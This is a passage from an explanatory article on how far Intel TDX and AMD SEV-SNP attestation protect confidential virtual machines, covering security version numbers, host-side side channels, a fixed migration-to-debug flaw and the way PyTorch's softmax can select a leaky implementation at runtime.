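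The report also contains security version numbers for the TDX module and other components. Intel raises a component's number when it fixes a vulnerability, and may also make machines with the old version show a reduced level of security, depending partly on how serious the flaw is. For a flaw rated as low as the one in *TDXdown*, customers should check that the module is recent enough rather than assume Intel has done this.

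A valid report therefore shows that a known program started on a genuine processor with known firmware, but it doesn't cover what the host does while the program runs. The host can block pages, interrupt the program or probe the cache without changing the fingerprint, and it can start doing so after the customer has checked the report.

Even the protection against direct reading can fail after attestation. Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw in the code for moving a virtual machine between servers that let a malicious host take full control of the virtual machine. CRN, a trade magazine, reports that the host could switch the machine from "migratable" to "debug" after it had passed attestation, which made its decrypted contents readable. Intel has fixed this flaw and four others that leaked the module's own memory, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers.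 The assessment did not cover attacks on memory-access patterns.

Wilke describes an attack on AMD's processors that forged SEV-SNP attestation reports, so users could not even be sure which program was running. SGX and TDX prevent that attack with a check when the machine starts.

Attestation could still help with side channels if someone tested the program first. An independent laboratory could run one version of the program with many inputs, compare the traces and publish that version's fingerprint with the results. A customer could then insist on that version. However, the fingerprint identifies only the code, and PyTorch's softmax chooses between a safe and a leaky implementation while it runs, depending on which instructions the processor appears to support. The laboratory would have to test both implementations, or the owner would have to remove the leaky one before building the program.
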